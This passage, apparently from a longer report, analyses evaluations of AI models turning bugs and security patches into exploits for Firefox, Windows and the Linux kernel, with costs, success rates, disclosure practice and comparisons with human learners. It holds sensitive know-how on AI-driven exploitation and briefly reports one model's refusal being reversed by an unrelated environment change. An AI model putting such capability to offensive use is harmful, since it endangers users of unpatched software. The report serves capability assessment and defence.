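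Anthropic then asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the bugs it had found. An exploit had to read and write a file on the target machine. The model succeeded twice in about 350 attempts, a rate of about 0.6 per cent. The attempts cost roughly $4,000 in total, or $2,000 per successful exploit. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that Claude was far better at finding bugs than at exploiting them, which gave defenders an advantage, but that this advantage was unlikely to last very long.

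Anthropic built a structured test of whether Mythos Preview could turn Firefox crashes into working exploits, which the web page *Firefox 147* summarises. The model gets crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories, and a copy of SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built a working exploit 181 times and gained partial control of the program in 29 more attempts.

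eWeek's *Claude Mythos Discovers 271 Security Bugs in Firefox* described this as scoring "90x better" than Anthropic's previous best model, evidently by dividing 181 by two. But 181 is a number of successful attempts, and there were only 50 categories of crash, so many of the exploits must have used the same bugs. The true number of distinct bugs could be very small. If the model had all the crashes in front of it, as the summary suggests, it could choose the easiest one every time. An agent that can exploit just one bug, and always picks it, would then succeed in every attempt. Another agent might be able to exploit all 50 bugs, each in one attempt out of five, and succeed only 20 per cent of the time if it worked through them in turn. The second agent would be far more worrying to anyone trying to decide which bugs to fix first.

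We can't calculate a success rate from the 181 full successes either without knowing the number of attempts. Anthropic must have run at least 210, because the 29 partial successes are counted separately. If it ran the same number for each of the 50 categories, it ran at least five per category, or 250 in total, and the success rate was 72 per cent or less. That is still a large improvement on 0.6 per cent, though some of it may have come from changes Anthropic made when it turned a loose exercise into a formal test.

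The test also left out important defences. Its target imitated the part of Firefox that handles web pages, but lacked the sandbox that normally confines that part. Ben Asher and colleagues called Opus 4.6's exploits "crude" for this reason and wrote that Firefox's other layers of defence would have stopped them. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), a full attack on Firefox combines an exploit for the confined part with a separate way out of the sandbox, so each of the 181 exploits was at most the first half of such an attack.

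### Eight exploits from 18 Firefox fixes

In June 2026 Xiao and colleagues ran a test that counted bugs instead of attempts. They also started the models one stage earlier, giving them a fix but no crash.

The researchers chose 18 security fixes for SpiderMonkey that Mozilla had shipped in Firefox 148 and 149. For each one, the model got the code change, the affected component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and builds of the engine from before and after the fix. They removed the test that Mozilla's developers had written for the fix, whereas Lee and Brumley had left such tests in ExploitBench. The model had no access to the internet, Mozilla's advisory or the original bug report.

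Six Claude models each had three attempts to trigger each bug, with up to three million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 bugs, Opus 4.8 triggered 11 and Opus 4.5 only 2. The researchers then gave each model its own fastest crash for each bug and three more attempts to build an exploit from it. To succeed, the exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript can't normally reach and fail on the repaired engine.

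Mythos Preview exploited eight bugs (44 per cent of the set). Opus 4.8 exploited two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each, and the other two models none. This comparison is fairer than the "90x" figure because every model had the same information, budget and grader. Mythos Preview exploited eight times as many bugs as Opus 4.6, but that ratio is very unstable because Opus 4.6 succeeded only once, and a second success would have cut it to four.

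Mythos Preview was also more consistent. When the researchers gave each of the three best models 50 attempts to trigger each bug, it triggered seven of the bugs on every attempt. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did this for only one bug. An attacker using Mythos Preview would spend less money on failed attempts, an advantage that scoring only the best of three attempts doesn't fully show.

The first exploit took just under an hour, and Mythos Preview had all eight after about 12 hours. These times are based on the fastest successful attempt on each bug, apparently with all attempts running in parallel, so the total computing was much larger. Xiao and colleagues compare these times with a median of 19 days between a fix becoming public and the release containing it. In the quickest case, Mythos Preview would have had an exploit 18 days before Mozilla released Firefox 148.

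"Would have" matters here because the researchers used only fixes that had been public for at least 90 days. They also told the model, in effect, which code changes mattered, whereas a real attacker would first have to pick the security fixes out of all the other changes to Firefox. The target was again the engine without the browser's sandbox.

### Eight more from Windows, without the source code

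Windows is harder in one way, because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 Windows kernel bugs from January and February 2026, later than any tested model's training data. Each bug could let an ordinary user gain higher privileges, an outcome a grader can easily check.

The models got what an attacker could have had on the day of the patch, including the old and new compiled files, their function names, Microsoft's advisory, an automatic reconstruction of the source code and a list of the functions that had changed. The researchers prepared the last two in advance, which took about two hours for the whole set. Each model then worked on a live Windows Server 2025 machine with an ordinary user's access. After each apparent success, the grader rebuilt the exploit and ran it on a fresh machine, and an AI judge checked that the attack used the assigned bug.

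With three attempts per bug, Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21, Opus 4.8 triggered 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 triggered 13 each. Mythos Preview produced its first crash after 31 minutes, and all 18 took less than six hours and cost about $2,200. It then built working exploits for eight of the bugs, each taking it from ordinary user to full control of the machine. These cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 per exploit.

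No other model managed this. In several attempts, Opus 4.8 could read and write kernel memory and had located the kernel, but it could not combine these primitives into full control. Opus 4.8 reached a crash on 15 bugs and Mythos Preview on 18, so a test that stopped at the crash would have placed them close together. Mythos Preview finished an exploit for eight bugs, while Opus 4.8 finished none.

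Microsoft's Exploitability Index had rated 14 of the 21 bugs "less likely" or "unlikely" to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the ratings reflect what human researchers can do and may need to change. Most of this evidence is fairly weak, because even the lowest rating allows that an attacker might trigger the bug to limited effect, and a crash is consistent with that. The stronger evidence is a single bug rated "unlikely" that Mythos Preview turned into full control.

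Xiao and colleagues write that software companies built their release schedules on the assumption that turning a patch into an attack takes "expert-weeks" and that few people can do it. They did not time any experts on these 39 patches, so their comparison between the model and human experts rests on the historical cases. They also write that a lone operator without specialised expertise could now work through a month of patches in an afternoon, but the Firefox exploits alone took 12 hours, using a harness that Anthropic's security researchers had built. They acknowledge that the operator would still have to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

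But their point about deadlines holds whether a human expert would have needed two weeks or six to write the exploit. They use Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates, as an example of fairly quick patching. It typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90 per cent of a company's devices, and it doesn't force them to restart until the eleventh day. An attacker who can write an exploit in hours therefore has plenty of time to use it before the devices are updated.

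### An open-weight model and six versions of Firefox

Anthropic controls who can use Mythos Preview. To find out what an attacker could do without access to it, Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM 5.3 led open-weight models on Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI and was six to seven months behind the best closed models.

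Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker. They gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day of that version's release, and kept it offline so that it couldn't look up anything published later. In one opening instruction, they told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. Without further help, it had to recognise the security fixes among the other changes and decide which flaws to combine.

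The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. GLM 5.3 achieved this against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. It had up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest success took about 12. Attacking each version cost about $1,000.

That $1,000 is the cost of one more attack once everything is ready. In total, Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, or about $17,000 per version, including preliminary tests and the work of building a realistic offline environment. An attacker could skip some of this because they would not need to recreate past conditions, but they would probably also have to experiment before finding a set-up that worked.

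The published fixes were not always enough for a working attack. In one attempt, GLM 5.3 used an upcoming fix for a memory bug to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's protections kept it from reaching the file. On the most recent versions, every successful attack also needed a second, unpublished flaw. KIberblick reports that the model rediscovered this flaw on its own in every attempt, so in those cases the test measured the discovery of a zero-day as well as the use of an N-day.

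The same second flaw may also make the six successes less independent than they seem. Three of the six Firefox versions involved were small updates to the other three, and neighbouring versions share nearly all their code. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Nobody has shown whether the same method works on 159.0, but the researchers expect the fix to make such attacks at least substantially harder.

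Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome without success, but they don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from them. Other results from the same month support their caution. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) describes XBOW's six-day Chrome exploit, which combined three bugs and ran code on Windows. An unreleased Anthropic model built five working chains of exploits in lab tests, with Chrome among the targets, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026). GLM 5.3's failure therefore probably reflects the limits of the model or the set-up more than any general barrier.

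No provider's safeguards interfered. The researchers presented the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. In ExploitGym, by contrast, OpenAI's default filters had blocked most of GPT-5.5's attempts before they began.

### Attempts, bugs and releases

The results are hard to compare because each test counted something different.

| Test | What the testers chose | What the model started with | What counted as success | Best result |
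|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found | The crashes | An exploit of the JavaScript engine, without the browser's sandbox | 181 successful attempts |
| N-day study, Firefox | 18 fixes for the JavaScript engine | The fix and its severity rating | Running code in the engine alone, without the browser's sandbox | 8 of 18 bugs |
| N-day study, Windows | 21 kernel bugs | The patched files and Microsoft's advisory | Going from ordinary user to full control | 8 of 21 bugs |
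| Epoch AI | 6 consecutive versions of Firefox | Everything public on release day | A web page that steals a file through the full browser | 6 of 6 versions |

Only the N-day study gives a conversion rate. It would be easy to read Epoch AI's six out of six as a rate of 100 per cent, and to conclude that GLM 5.3 is better at this work than Mythos Preview. But GLM 5.3 needed only one usable combination of flaws per version, and it could choose from all the fixes waiting to ship. Firefox 159 contained 167 security patches, according to Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*. Suppose an agent can exploit any given patch with a probability of only 2 per cent, and suppose the patches are independent and it has time to try them all. The chance that at least one of the 167 works is

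$$1-(1-0.02)^{167}\approx 0.97$$

So an agent that turns very few bugs into working exploits could still break into nearly every release. The 97 per cent figure is the relevant one for Firefox users, and the 2 per cent figure for anyone judging how severe a particular bug is.

The end points differ just as much. Epoch AI's attack had to get past the protections of a complete browser, which makes its six successes more impressive than they would be on the engine alone, but stealing a file may be easier than running arbitrary code. The costs don't show which test was harder either, because the figures of about $1,000 per Firefox version and $2,000 per Windows exploit are for different results and for models with different prices per token.

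GLM 5.3's success also makes it harder to rely on older tests as a warning. The blog post *a year to fix security* reports that the model scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, well below GPT-6 Astra's 100. That score alone might have suggested that GLM 5.3 would get stuck partway through a real browser attack. It did get stuck, but it could look for a different bug, which an agent in ExploitBench isn't supposed to do.

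### What fresh bugs solve and what they cost

Ben Asher and colleagues had worried that models might have memorised solutions to old Firefox bugs. Xiao and colleagues could rule this out for the Windows bugs. But the training data for a model that Anthropic develops next year may include information about all 21 bugs, and the same test could then no longer rule out memorisation.

Testers can also avoid saturation by switching to newer bugs, which are plentiful. According to Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, Mozilla has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes since February 2026 as in the same period of 2025, after it began searching for bugs with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But a new test can be saturated from the start. GLM 5.3 scored six out of six on Firefox, so Epoch AI would have had to compare times and costs to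 show that another model was stronger. On Chrome it scored zero, so a weaker model couldn't have scored lower.

The bugs that AI finds may also be atypical. Opus 4.6 found every crash in the Firefox 147 test. If models tend to be good at exploiting the kinds of bug they are good at finding, tests on such bugs will overstate how well they exploit other bugs. Antipov reports that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM 5.3 can exploit some bugs that stronger models had found earlier.

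Small samples are a more immediate problem. Mythos Preview succeeded on 8 of 18 Firefox bugs, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 25 to 66 per cent for its underlying success rate. For the 21 Windows bugs, the interval is about 21 to 59 per cent. The study therefore can't show whether the Windows bugs were harder for Mythos Preview, though Xiao and colleagues had good reason to expect that they would be. ExploitGym's 898 bugs give much narrower ranges, but its researchers had to accept old bugs to get that many.

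Repeating a test is harder still, because the software keeps changing. Firefox moved to weekly updates during 2026, and Antipov writes that Mozilla is again keeping the tests for its fixes private until the fixes ship. Mozilla also plans to spread out fixes for different layers of defence, so that attackers don't learn of a flaw in the page-handling part and a way out of the sandbox in the same week. If Epoch AI ran its test on Firefox again next spring and a newer model did worse, the cause could be the model, these changes or the fix for the second flaw. Testers could rerun the old versions instead, but then the bugs would no longer be fresh. The safest comparison is between models that attempt the same bugs at about the same time, as Anthropic's six did.

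According to Braun and Kerschbaumer, Mozilla used to group memory bugs found by its own staff under a single public entry, but now publishes an entry for each. Random samples of 20 entries from before and after the change would therefore not be directly comparable, because an earlier entry could cover several bugs.

Testers who work with fresh bugs also have a duty to the software's users. People who find a flaw usually give the product's maker up to 90 days to fix it before they publish it, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. In the article, the security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that this no longer makes sense, partly because the first person to find a bug can't assume that nobody else has found it. Xiao and colleagues avoided the most sensitive period by choosing Firefox fixes that were at least 90 days old, which made their test less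 realistic. Epoch AI knew of an unpublished flaw and released its report on 29 October, two days after Mozilla's fix. Publishing the working exploits as well would have let other researchers check them, but it would also have let attackers use them against Firefox users who had not yet updated.

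## OpenAI's Linux kernel run: counting and costing exploits at scale

In October 2026 OpenAI ran a team of AI agents on the Linux kernel without giving them a list of bugs, whereas the models in the Firefox and Windows tests worked mostly on known bugs. The agents looked for flaws, tried to exploit them and wrote patches. OpenAI published the results on 4 November.

The goal was local privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account on a machine gains root, or full administrator, access. Such an exploit gives an attacker control of the machine, but they need another way to get in first. kernelCTF pays for the same kind of attack.

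News reports differ on which model the agents used and how long the run took. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) names GPT-6 Cyber, while Fikar, in *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře*, names GPT-5.6 Cyber. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, describes an unreleased model, which fits GPT-6 Cyber better. Amprazis (2026), in *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες*, gives 30 hours, while Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives ten days of "execution and analysis". Both durations could be right if the agents finished in 30 hours and the analysis took the rest of the ten days.

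### From 2,308 candidates to 948 vulnerabilities

The work went through discovery, reproduction, exploitability assessment, patching and human review. The table uses the counts from Radar Digital.

| Stage | What came out of it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Possible flaws | 2,308 |
| Reproduction | Flaws that the agents triggered in isolated virtual machines | 1,724 |
| Exploitability assessment | Working privilege-escalation exploits | 1,169 |
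| Exploitability assessment, after removing duplicates | Distinct vulnerabilities with a working exploit | 948 |
| Patching | Vulnerabilities with a proposed patch | 948 |
| Human review | Reports and patches sent to the kernel's maintainers | Hundreds |

In the reproduction stage, OpenAI's agents did the kind of validation work that had been slowing human researchers down. InfoQ (2026) reported that in April 2026 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini had several hundred crashes that he had not had time to validate and was withholding from the kernel's maintainers. Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the Redis database, commented at the time that models were increasingly doing this filtering themselves by discarding whatever a second pass could not reproduce. OpenAI's agents discarded 584 candidates this way. Some of those may have been real flaws that the agents failed to trigger.

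OpenAI ran the exploits on virtual machines with a standard Linux distribution and left the distribution's protections on. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, mentions two: randomisation of the kernel's location in memory, and a processor feature that stops the kernel from running code in an ordinary program's memory. ExploitGym's main comparison, by contrast, had the standard defences off. Some of the 948 exploits might still fail on a distribution that exposes less of the kernel to ordinary users.

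OpenAI grouped the 1,169 exploits into 948 vulnerabilities by checking which exploits were variants of each other and which fixes they required. The headline figure of 948 is therefore a count of bugs, unlike the 181 successful attempts in the Firefox 147 test.

The agents also produced proofs of concept for information leaks, which let an attacker read data that the kernel should keep private. Radar Digital counts 291 of these and Fikar counts 219, so one of them probably transposed two digits. A leak is often a useful primitive, but OpenAI did not include leaks in its count of 948.

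### Why 55 per cent is not a benchmark score

The run converted 41 per cent of all 2,308 candidates into exploits, or 55 per cent of the 1,724 reproduced flaws. The second figure looks close to the 48.5 per cent that GPT-6 Cyber scored on ExploitGym, and far higher than the 11 per cent that GPT-5.5 scored on that benchmark's kernel bugs.

Neither comparison is meaningful, because OpenAI's system chose its own bugs. ExploitGym gives every model the same 898 bugs and counts every failure, while the totals from OpenAI's run leave out any bug the agents overlooked. The agents also began by selecting the parts of the code that seemed most worth auditing, as Leong explains, so the candidates weren't a representative sample of the kernel's bugs.

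The rate also depends on how sure the agents have to be before they report a candidate. If they had reported only their 1,200 most promising candidates, and 900 of those had led to exploits, the rate would have been 75 per cent instead of 41, but the system would have produced 48 fewer exploits.

Even the 55 per cent conversion rate is uncertain, because OpenAI removed duplicates from the exploits but the 1,724 reproduced flaws may still contain some. If duplicates were as common among the flaws as among the exploits, there would be about 1,400 distinct flaws and the rate would be about 68 per cent.

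The yield of 948 is the more useful result because it shows how many ways to gain root an organisation could find in the current kernel for about a million dollars, which a fixed test can't show. A run like this also has no maximum score, so it won't saturate as ExploitBench did, at least until the software runs short of bugs. But it doesn't show how well the system would do on a bug that somebody else chose. A maintainer with one worrying crash report needs to know whether that bug is exploitable, and an agent that finds many exploits when it can move on to easier bugs may still be bad at judging that one.

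Testers could estimate how many flaws the run missed by repeating it on the same version of the kernel with a different system. Biologists use this method to count fish in a lake. If the first run finds $n_1$ exploitable flaws, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ are in both, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If the second system found 900 flaws, and 600 of them were among OpenAI's 948, the estimated total would be 1,422, and OpenAI's run would have found two-thirds of them. But the formula assumes that the two systems find flaws independently. AI systems probably tend to notice the same ones, in which case the true total would be higher.

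### What the July run found

OpenAI had done a similar run in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker general model. According to Radar Digital, Sol found and exploited 166 distinct vulnerabilities for $513,690, or about $3,090 each. The October run found 5.7 times as many at less than half the cost per vulnerability, even though kernel developers had spent three more months fixing bugs.

OpenAI also spent 2.4 times as much in October. With that budget, Sol would have found about 390 vulnerabilities if its yield had grown in proportion to spending. The newer model found 2.4 times that many. The difference between the models may be larger than this, because the easiest bugs usually turn up first, so doubling the budget rarely doubles the yield. It may also be smaller, if OpenAI improved the rest of the system between the two runs.

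OpenAI examined a sample of 166 exploits and found at least ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted. Slashdot credits the techniques to the new model, but 166 is also the number of vulnerabilities from July, so the sample may have been Sol's exploits. Either way, the techniques are evidence that the agents were not just repeating published exploits.

### What $1,279 pays for

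The October run cost about $1.21 million in API fees, which customers pay to use a model. That comes to $1,279 per exploitable vulnerability. The table compares this with costs from other tests.

| Test and model | Cost per working exploit | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 | $259 | One attempt at each of 898 known bugs, with defences off |
| ExploitBench, Mythos Preview | About $1,400 | Three attempts at each of 41 known bugs, with defences on |
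| Windows patches, Mythos Preview | About $2,000 | Building exploits for known bugs, after a separate stage to trigger them |
| Linux kernel, July, GPT-5.6 Sol | About $3,090 | Finding, reproducing, exploiting and patching |
| Linux kernel, October, unreleased model | $1,279 | Finding, reproducing, exploiting and patching |

OpenAI's October exploits cost less than the Windows ones, even though the price includes finding and patching the bugs. This doesn't show that Linux is easier to attack or that OpenAI's model is better at exploitation than Mythos Preview, because Anthropic paid for every failed attempt on 21 Windows bugs that the researchers had picked, while OpenAI's agents could spend their budget on whatever looked promising.

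Cost per exploit also depends on how many bugs the software contains. If maintainers fix all 948 vulnerabilities and OpenAI repeats the run, the same model will probably find fewer, and each will cost more. The model would look worse even though it hadn't changed. But the higher cost would be good news for kernel maintainers, because attackers would have to pay more too.

The $1.21 million excludes the salaries of the people who built the system, earlier runs such as the one in July, the cost of training the model, and human review. It is also based on the fees OpenAI charges, which may be more or less than what the computing costs OpenAI. OpenAI is handling many of the remaining reports through Patch the Planet, its programme for fixing open-source software. In work it has described from that programme, security engineers confirm the strongest findings by hand. If an engineer who costs $1,000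 a day spent one day on each of the 948 vulnerabilities, the total cost per vulnerability would rise to nearly $2,300.

An attacker would skip the review and the patches and need only one exploit that worked on the target. The average cost of 948 is therefore a poor guide to what an attack would cost.

### Would the bounties come to $66.3 million?

OpenAI compared its costs with contest bounties, which would reportedly have come to as much as $66.3 million for these exploits, about 55 times the API fees. The $66.3 million averages about $70,000 per vulnerability, just under the $71,337 that kernelCTF pays for a new, reliable exploit that earns all three standard bonuses on its main target. OpenAI therefore seems to have assumed that nearly every exploit would earn nearly every bonus.

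kernelCTF could not pay out anything like this amount under its own rules. One reward per version of the main target, with a new version every two to four weeks, comes to 13 to 26 rewards a year. If OpenAI won every one of them at the full $71,337, it would earn between $0.9 million and $1.9 million in a year, roughly what the run cost. Claiming a reward for all 948 vulnerabilities would take between 36 and 73 years. kernelCTF's other target would bring in some more money, but other developers would also fix many of the bugs long before OpenAI could submit them.

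Google would be unlikely to relax those limits at current prices. The $66.3 million is almost four times the total it paid in bounties in 2025, and it had already cut many payments when AI made Chrome bug reports plentiful.

The comparison is more convincing for a single exploit. Google paid $92,337 for the GhostLock exploit in 2026, so $1,279 for a similar result is very cheap. But Google's price depends on such exploits being scarce, and they would no longer be scarce if there were 948 of them.

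### Maintainers with more reports than reviewers

By the end of the ten days, developers had merged fixes for 61 of the 948 vulnerabilities and were preparing patches for another 43. A further 299, about a third of the total, were under public discussion. Radar Digital notes that these figures partly reflect independent work by Linux developers. OpenAI's reports may have prompted some of the discussion, so not all 299 can be counted as bugs that others found first.

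OpenAI writes that maintainers are moving quickly. At 61 fixes every ten days, they would still need about five months to fix all 948 bugs, on top of their existing work. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026) reports that versions 6.9 to 6.19 of the kernel fixed an average of about 500 bugs each with entries in the CVE catalogue. Version 7.2 fixed more than 1,500. The figures come from Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions and joked that some random tools had become a little better at finding bugs. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that maintainers were calling themselves "completely overwhelmed" even before OpenAI published its run.

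Review is probably the scarcest resource, because an AI-written patch still needs somebody who knows that part of the kernel to check it. In November, kernel developer Lorenzo Stoakes announced that he would stop offering reviews outside the areas he maintains. AI-generated work had gone from appearing once a week to making up half of what he saw in review, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, was a little more hopeful. The lead developer of one part of the kernel had told him that fixes there were now arriving faster than new reports, though Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point.

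Neither of them was talking about OpenAI's run specifically. The closest thing to an official response came around the end of November, when Torvalds accepted new rules for reporting security bugs. Antipov (2026), in *Нашли дыру в Linux с помощью ИИ — забудьте о секретности*, presents OpenAI's 948 vulnerabilities as part of the background to these rules. Under the rules, bug reporters who use AI should also prepare and test a fix, which OpenAI's system already does. Reporters should also work out whether an attacker would gain anything new on a properly configured machine.

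The rules make it hard to submit hundreds of reports at once. A newcomer has to send one report and wait until somebody confirms that it is in good shape before sending more (Rudra, 2026, *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*). If a reporter doesn't answer questions within seven days, the maintainers will probably drop the report. A company with 948 findings therefore needs enough people who understand them to answer the maintainers' questions in time.

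Reporters must also treat any bug found with AI as public from the start, because several researchers often find the same one within a day. They post the fix and a description of it openly, but send the report and the code that triggers the bug to the maintainers privately. Posting the fix openly gets it to users sooner, but attackers can read it too. GLM 5.3 used fixes like these to help build its Firefox attacks.

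## How people learn exploit development and how AI agents do it

Under the Linux kernel's new rules, anyone who reports a bug is expected to answer the maintainers' questions about it, even if an AI agent found the bug and wrote the fix. People have usually learned to answer such questions through long practice on exercises, contests and real software. Agents acquire the skill differently, so a scale based on human experience, such as AISI's range from apprentice to expert, may not fit them well.

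### From exercises to real software

Self-study seems to be the usual way into hacking. Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, surveyed 29 people who had tried challenges from Austria's national hacking contest. Of these, 93 per cent had taught themselves, 55 per cent had learned through formal education, and 31 per cent on the job.

Many learners start on free practice platforms such as pwn.college. It began in 2018 as an advanced optional university course, opened to the public in 2020 and became the basis of a required introductory course in 2022, according to *Open Cybersecurity Education* (Nelson, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026). Learners solve contest-style challenges on a ready-made Linux machine in their browser, so they don't have to install and configure the tools first. *DOJO* (Nelson and Shoshitaishvili, 2024) reported more than 10,000 students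 and over a million solved challenges, or roughly 100 per student. By November 2025, more than 50,000 people had solved at least one challenge.

Ordinary contest challenges are a poor starting point, because the only feedback a player gets is whether the flag is right. Nelson and Shoshitaishvili (2024) write in *PWN The Learning Curve* that many novices find them too difficult and intimidating to learn from. pwn.college therefore splits each skill into small steps. Its staff look for challenges where many learners stop and add easier ones before them.

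pwn.college recommends that learners take four beginners' courses, with 386 challenges in total, and then an introduction to cybersecurity with 183 more, before they reach the course on program security. Even completing the full curriculum doesn't make someone a professional. The platform's website describes people who can contribute usefully to the security industry as having continued beyond pwn.college.

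Many students in the optional course report spending 20 to 30 hours a week on it, or 300 to 500 hours over a semester. They are computer science students who chose a course they knew to be demanding, so other people might need longer to learn the same material.

Learners also help each other a lot. Nelson and colleagues write that people who ask a question in pwn.college's chat rooms often get an answer within minutes. In nearly every semester they tracked, the most helpful person there was a volunteer with no connection to the university. Practice sites differ in how they teach, but Votipka, Zhang and Mazurek reviewed 31 popular hacking exercises, interviewed the organisers of 15, and found that the exercises generally suited students' existing experience.

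People who go further tend to specialise. Lee, the co-author of ExploitBench, has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities. Learning one browser engine well takes a long time, and much of that knowledge is of little use against, say, the Windows kernel.

### Where beginners stop

Nelson and colleagues report how long people keep using pwn.college rather than how many finish a course. They measure this as the time between a learner's first and most recent solved challenge.

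| Time between first and latest solve | Learners | Share of about 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90 days | More than 13,500 | 27% |
| More than 180 days | 7,405 | 15% |
| More than a year | 3,833 | 8% |

These figures are rough. Someone who solved one challenge in January and another the following February counts as having stayed for more than a year, and someone who joined last month can't yet have stayed for 90 days. But most people evidently stop within three months, even though the platform is free and its staff have worked for years to make it easier.

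People drop out of contests faster. In 2019, 46,052 teams registered for picoCTF, the high-school contest that Claude later entered, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022). Over the two weeks, 18,201 teams solved at least one problem, and 13 of those, or one in 1,400, solved all 124. Many of the teams that solved nothing may never have tried, since registration was free.

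In *I'm trying to learn. . . and I'm shooting myself in the foot*, Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues observed beginners getting stuck. Between April 2023 and April 2024, they gave 37 people an hour to exploit a small program. Some participants also tried a second program, bringing the total to 51 attempts. Participants had the source code, and the standard defences were turned off. They got a hint every ten minutes. The first named the flaw, the second located it, and later ones explained how to use it.

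Participants reached the last step, building the input that captures the flag, in all but one of the attempts, but they solved only 41 per cent. This shows that a beginner who knows what the flaw is, where it is and roughly how to use it will often still fail. Because the hints probably helped many participants reach the last step, the result doesn't show that beginners find bugs easily and fail only at exploitation. ExploitGym gives AI agents similar help, on much larger programs.

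The beginners often couldn't find help online because they didn't know the right words to search for. When they found a relevant page, they misread it or couldn't apply it to their own program, and the least experienced couldn't fill in details the page left out. Many ended up trying commands and searches with no clear goal. One contest organiser estimated from logs that beginners spend an average of 53 minutes on such a challenge before finishing or giving up.

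### What experts have that beginners lack

Experts seem to look for bugs by the same process as non-experts, but with a wider variety of security experience to draw on. *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery* (Votipka, 2020) reports this from interviews with 25 software testers and hackers. The experts' searches also depended on how well they knew the underlying system.

Votipka also observed reverse engineers at work. The engineers first got an overview of the program, then scanned its parts for anything of interest, and finally ran experiments to test specific ideas. An agent's transcript may look similar. But if beginners and experts also share this process, we can't tell much about skill from it, so the similarity wouldn't show that the agent is good and bad at the same things as a person.

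These studies are about finding bugs, and nobody seems to have studied exploit developers in the same detail. The studies also start after someone has picked a target. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* proposes starting Votipka's process with an additional step, where a team deliberately chooses which software to examine. Choosing targets is part of a professional's skill, but the organizers of contests and most AI tests choose them for the participants.

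We can still only guess how long a beginner needs to become good at exploiting real software. A survey of professionals would leave out everyone who quit. Mattei and colleagues point out that following learners over several challenges would have the same problem, because those who struggle most would drop out.

### How an agent goes about it

A beginner who gets stuck usually gets a hint or stops for the evening. Someone running an agent can start another attempt, or fifty at once, as Xiao and colleagues did when they measured how reliably models triggered Firefox bugs. An agent can also continue a single attempt for far longer than most people would. For example, Epoch AI let GLM 5.3 work on each version of Firefox for up to 48 hours.

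Agents don't have beginners' trouble with search terms either, because they have already learned from an enormous amount of public material. Lee and Brumley found that agents drew on general techniques for a type of bug and didn't usually reproduce a known exploit. Agents and beginners learn from some of the same material. Researchers have trained language models on old challenges from pwn.college's collection, and public write-ups were crucial to that training.

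A single model can also work across fields that people usually treat as separate careers. Mythos Preview exploited bugs in browser engines and in the Linux and Windows kernels. Cheng and colleagues also tested it on 12 flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, that came to light after the models' training data ended. It was the only model to exploit each flaw at least once in eight attempts. A security team could hire specialists for each of these fields, but few individuals could work in all of them.

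People improve gradually, while a new version of a model can give all its users a large gain on the same day. Cheng and colleagues write that the strongest models of February 2026 could barely develop exploits even in simulations with most defences off. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, built complete attacks on widely used software. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, which makes the jump look smaller, but a February assessment of the best available model would still have been badly out of date by May.

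Some of the agents' failures would be strange in a person. Cloudflare reports that Mythos Preview refused to do vulnerability research on a project, then agreed to do the same research on the same code after an unrelated change to the project's environment. The fixed memory addresses that agents submitted in ExploitBench were typically obvious placeholder numbers, which a person who knew enough to attempt a browser exploit would be unlikely to submit. Opus 4.7 tended to give up on ExploitGym tasks after a few minutes, which is more familiar behavior, though a person could explain why they gave up.

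### Lee's reading of the transcripts

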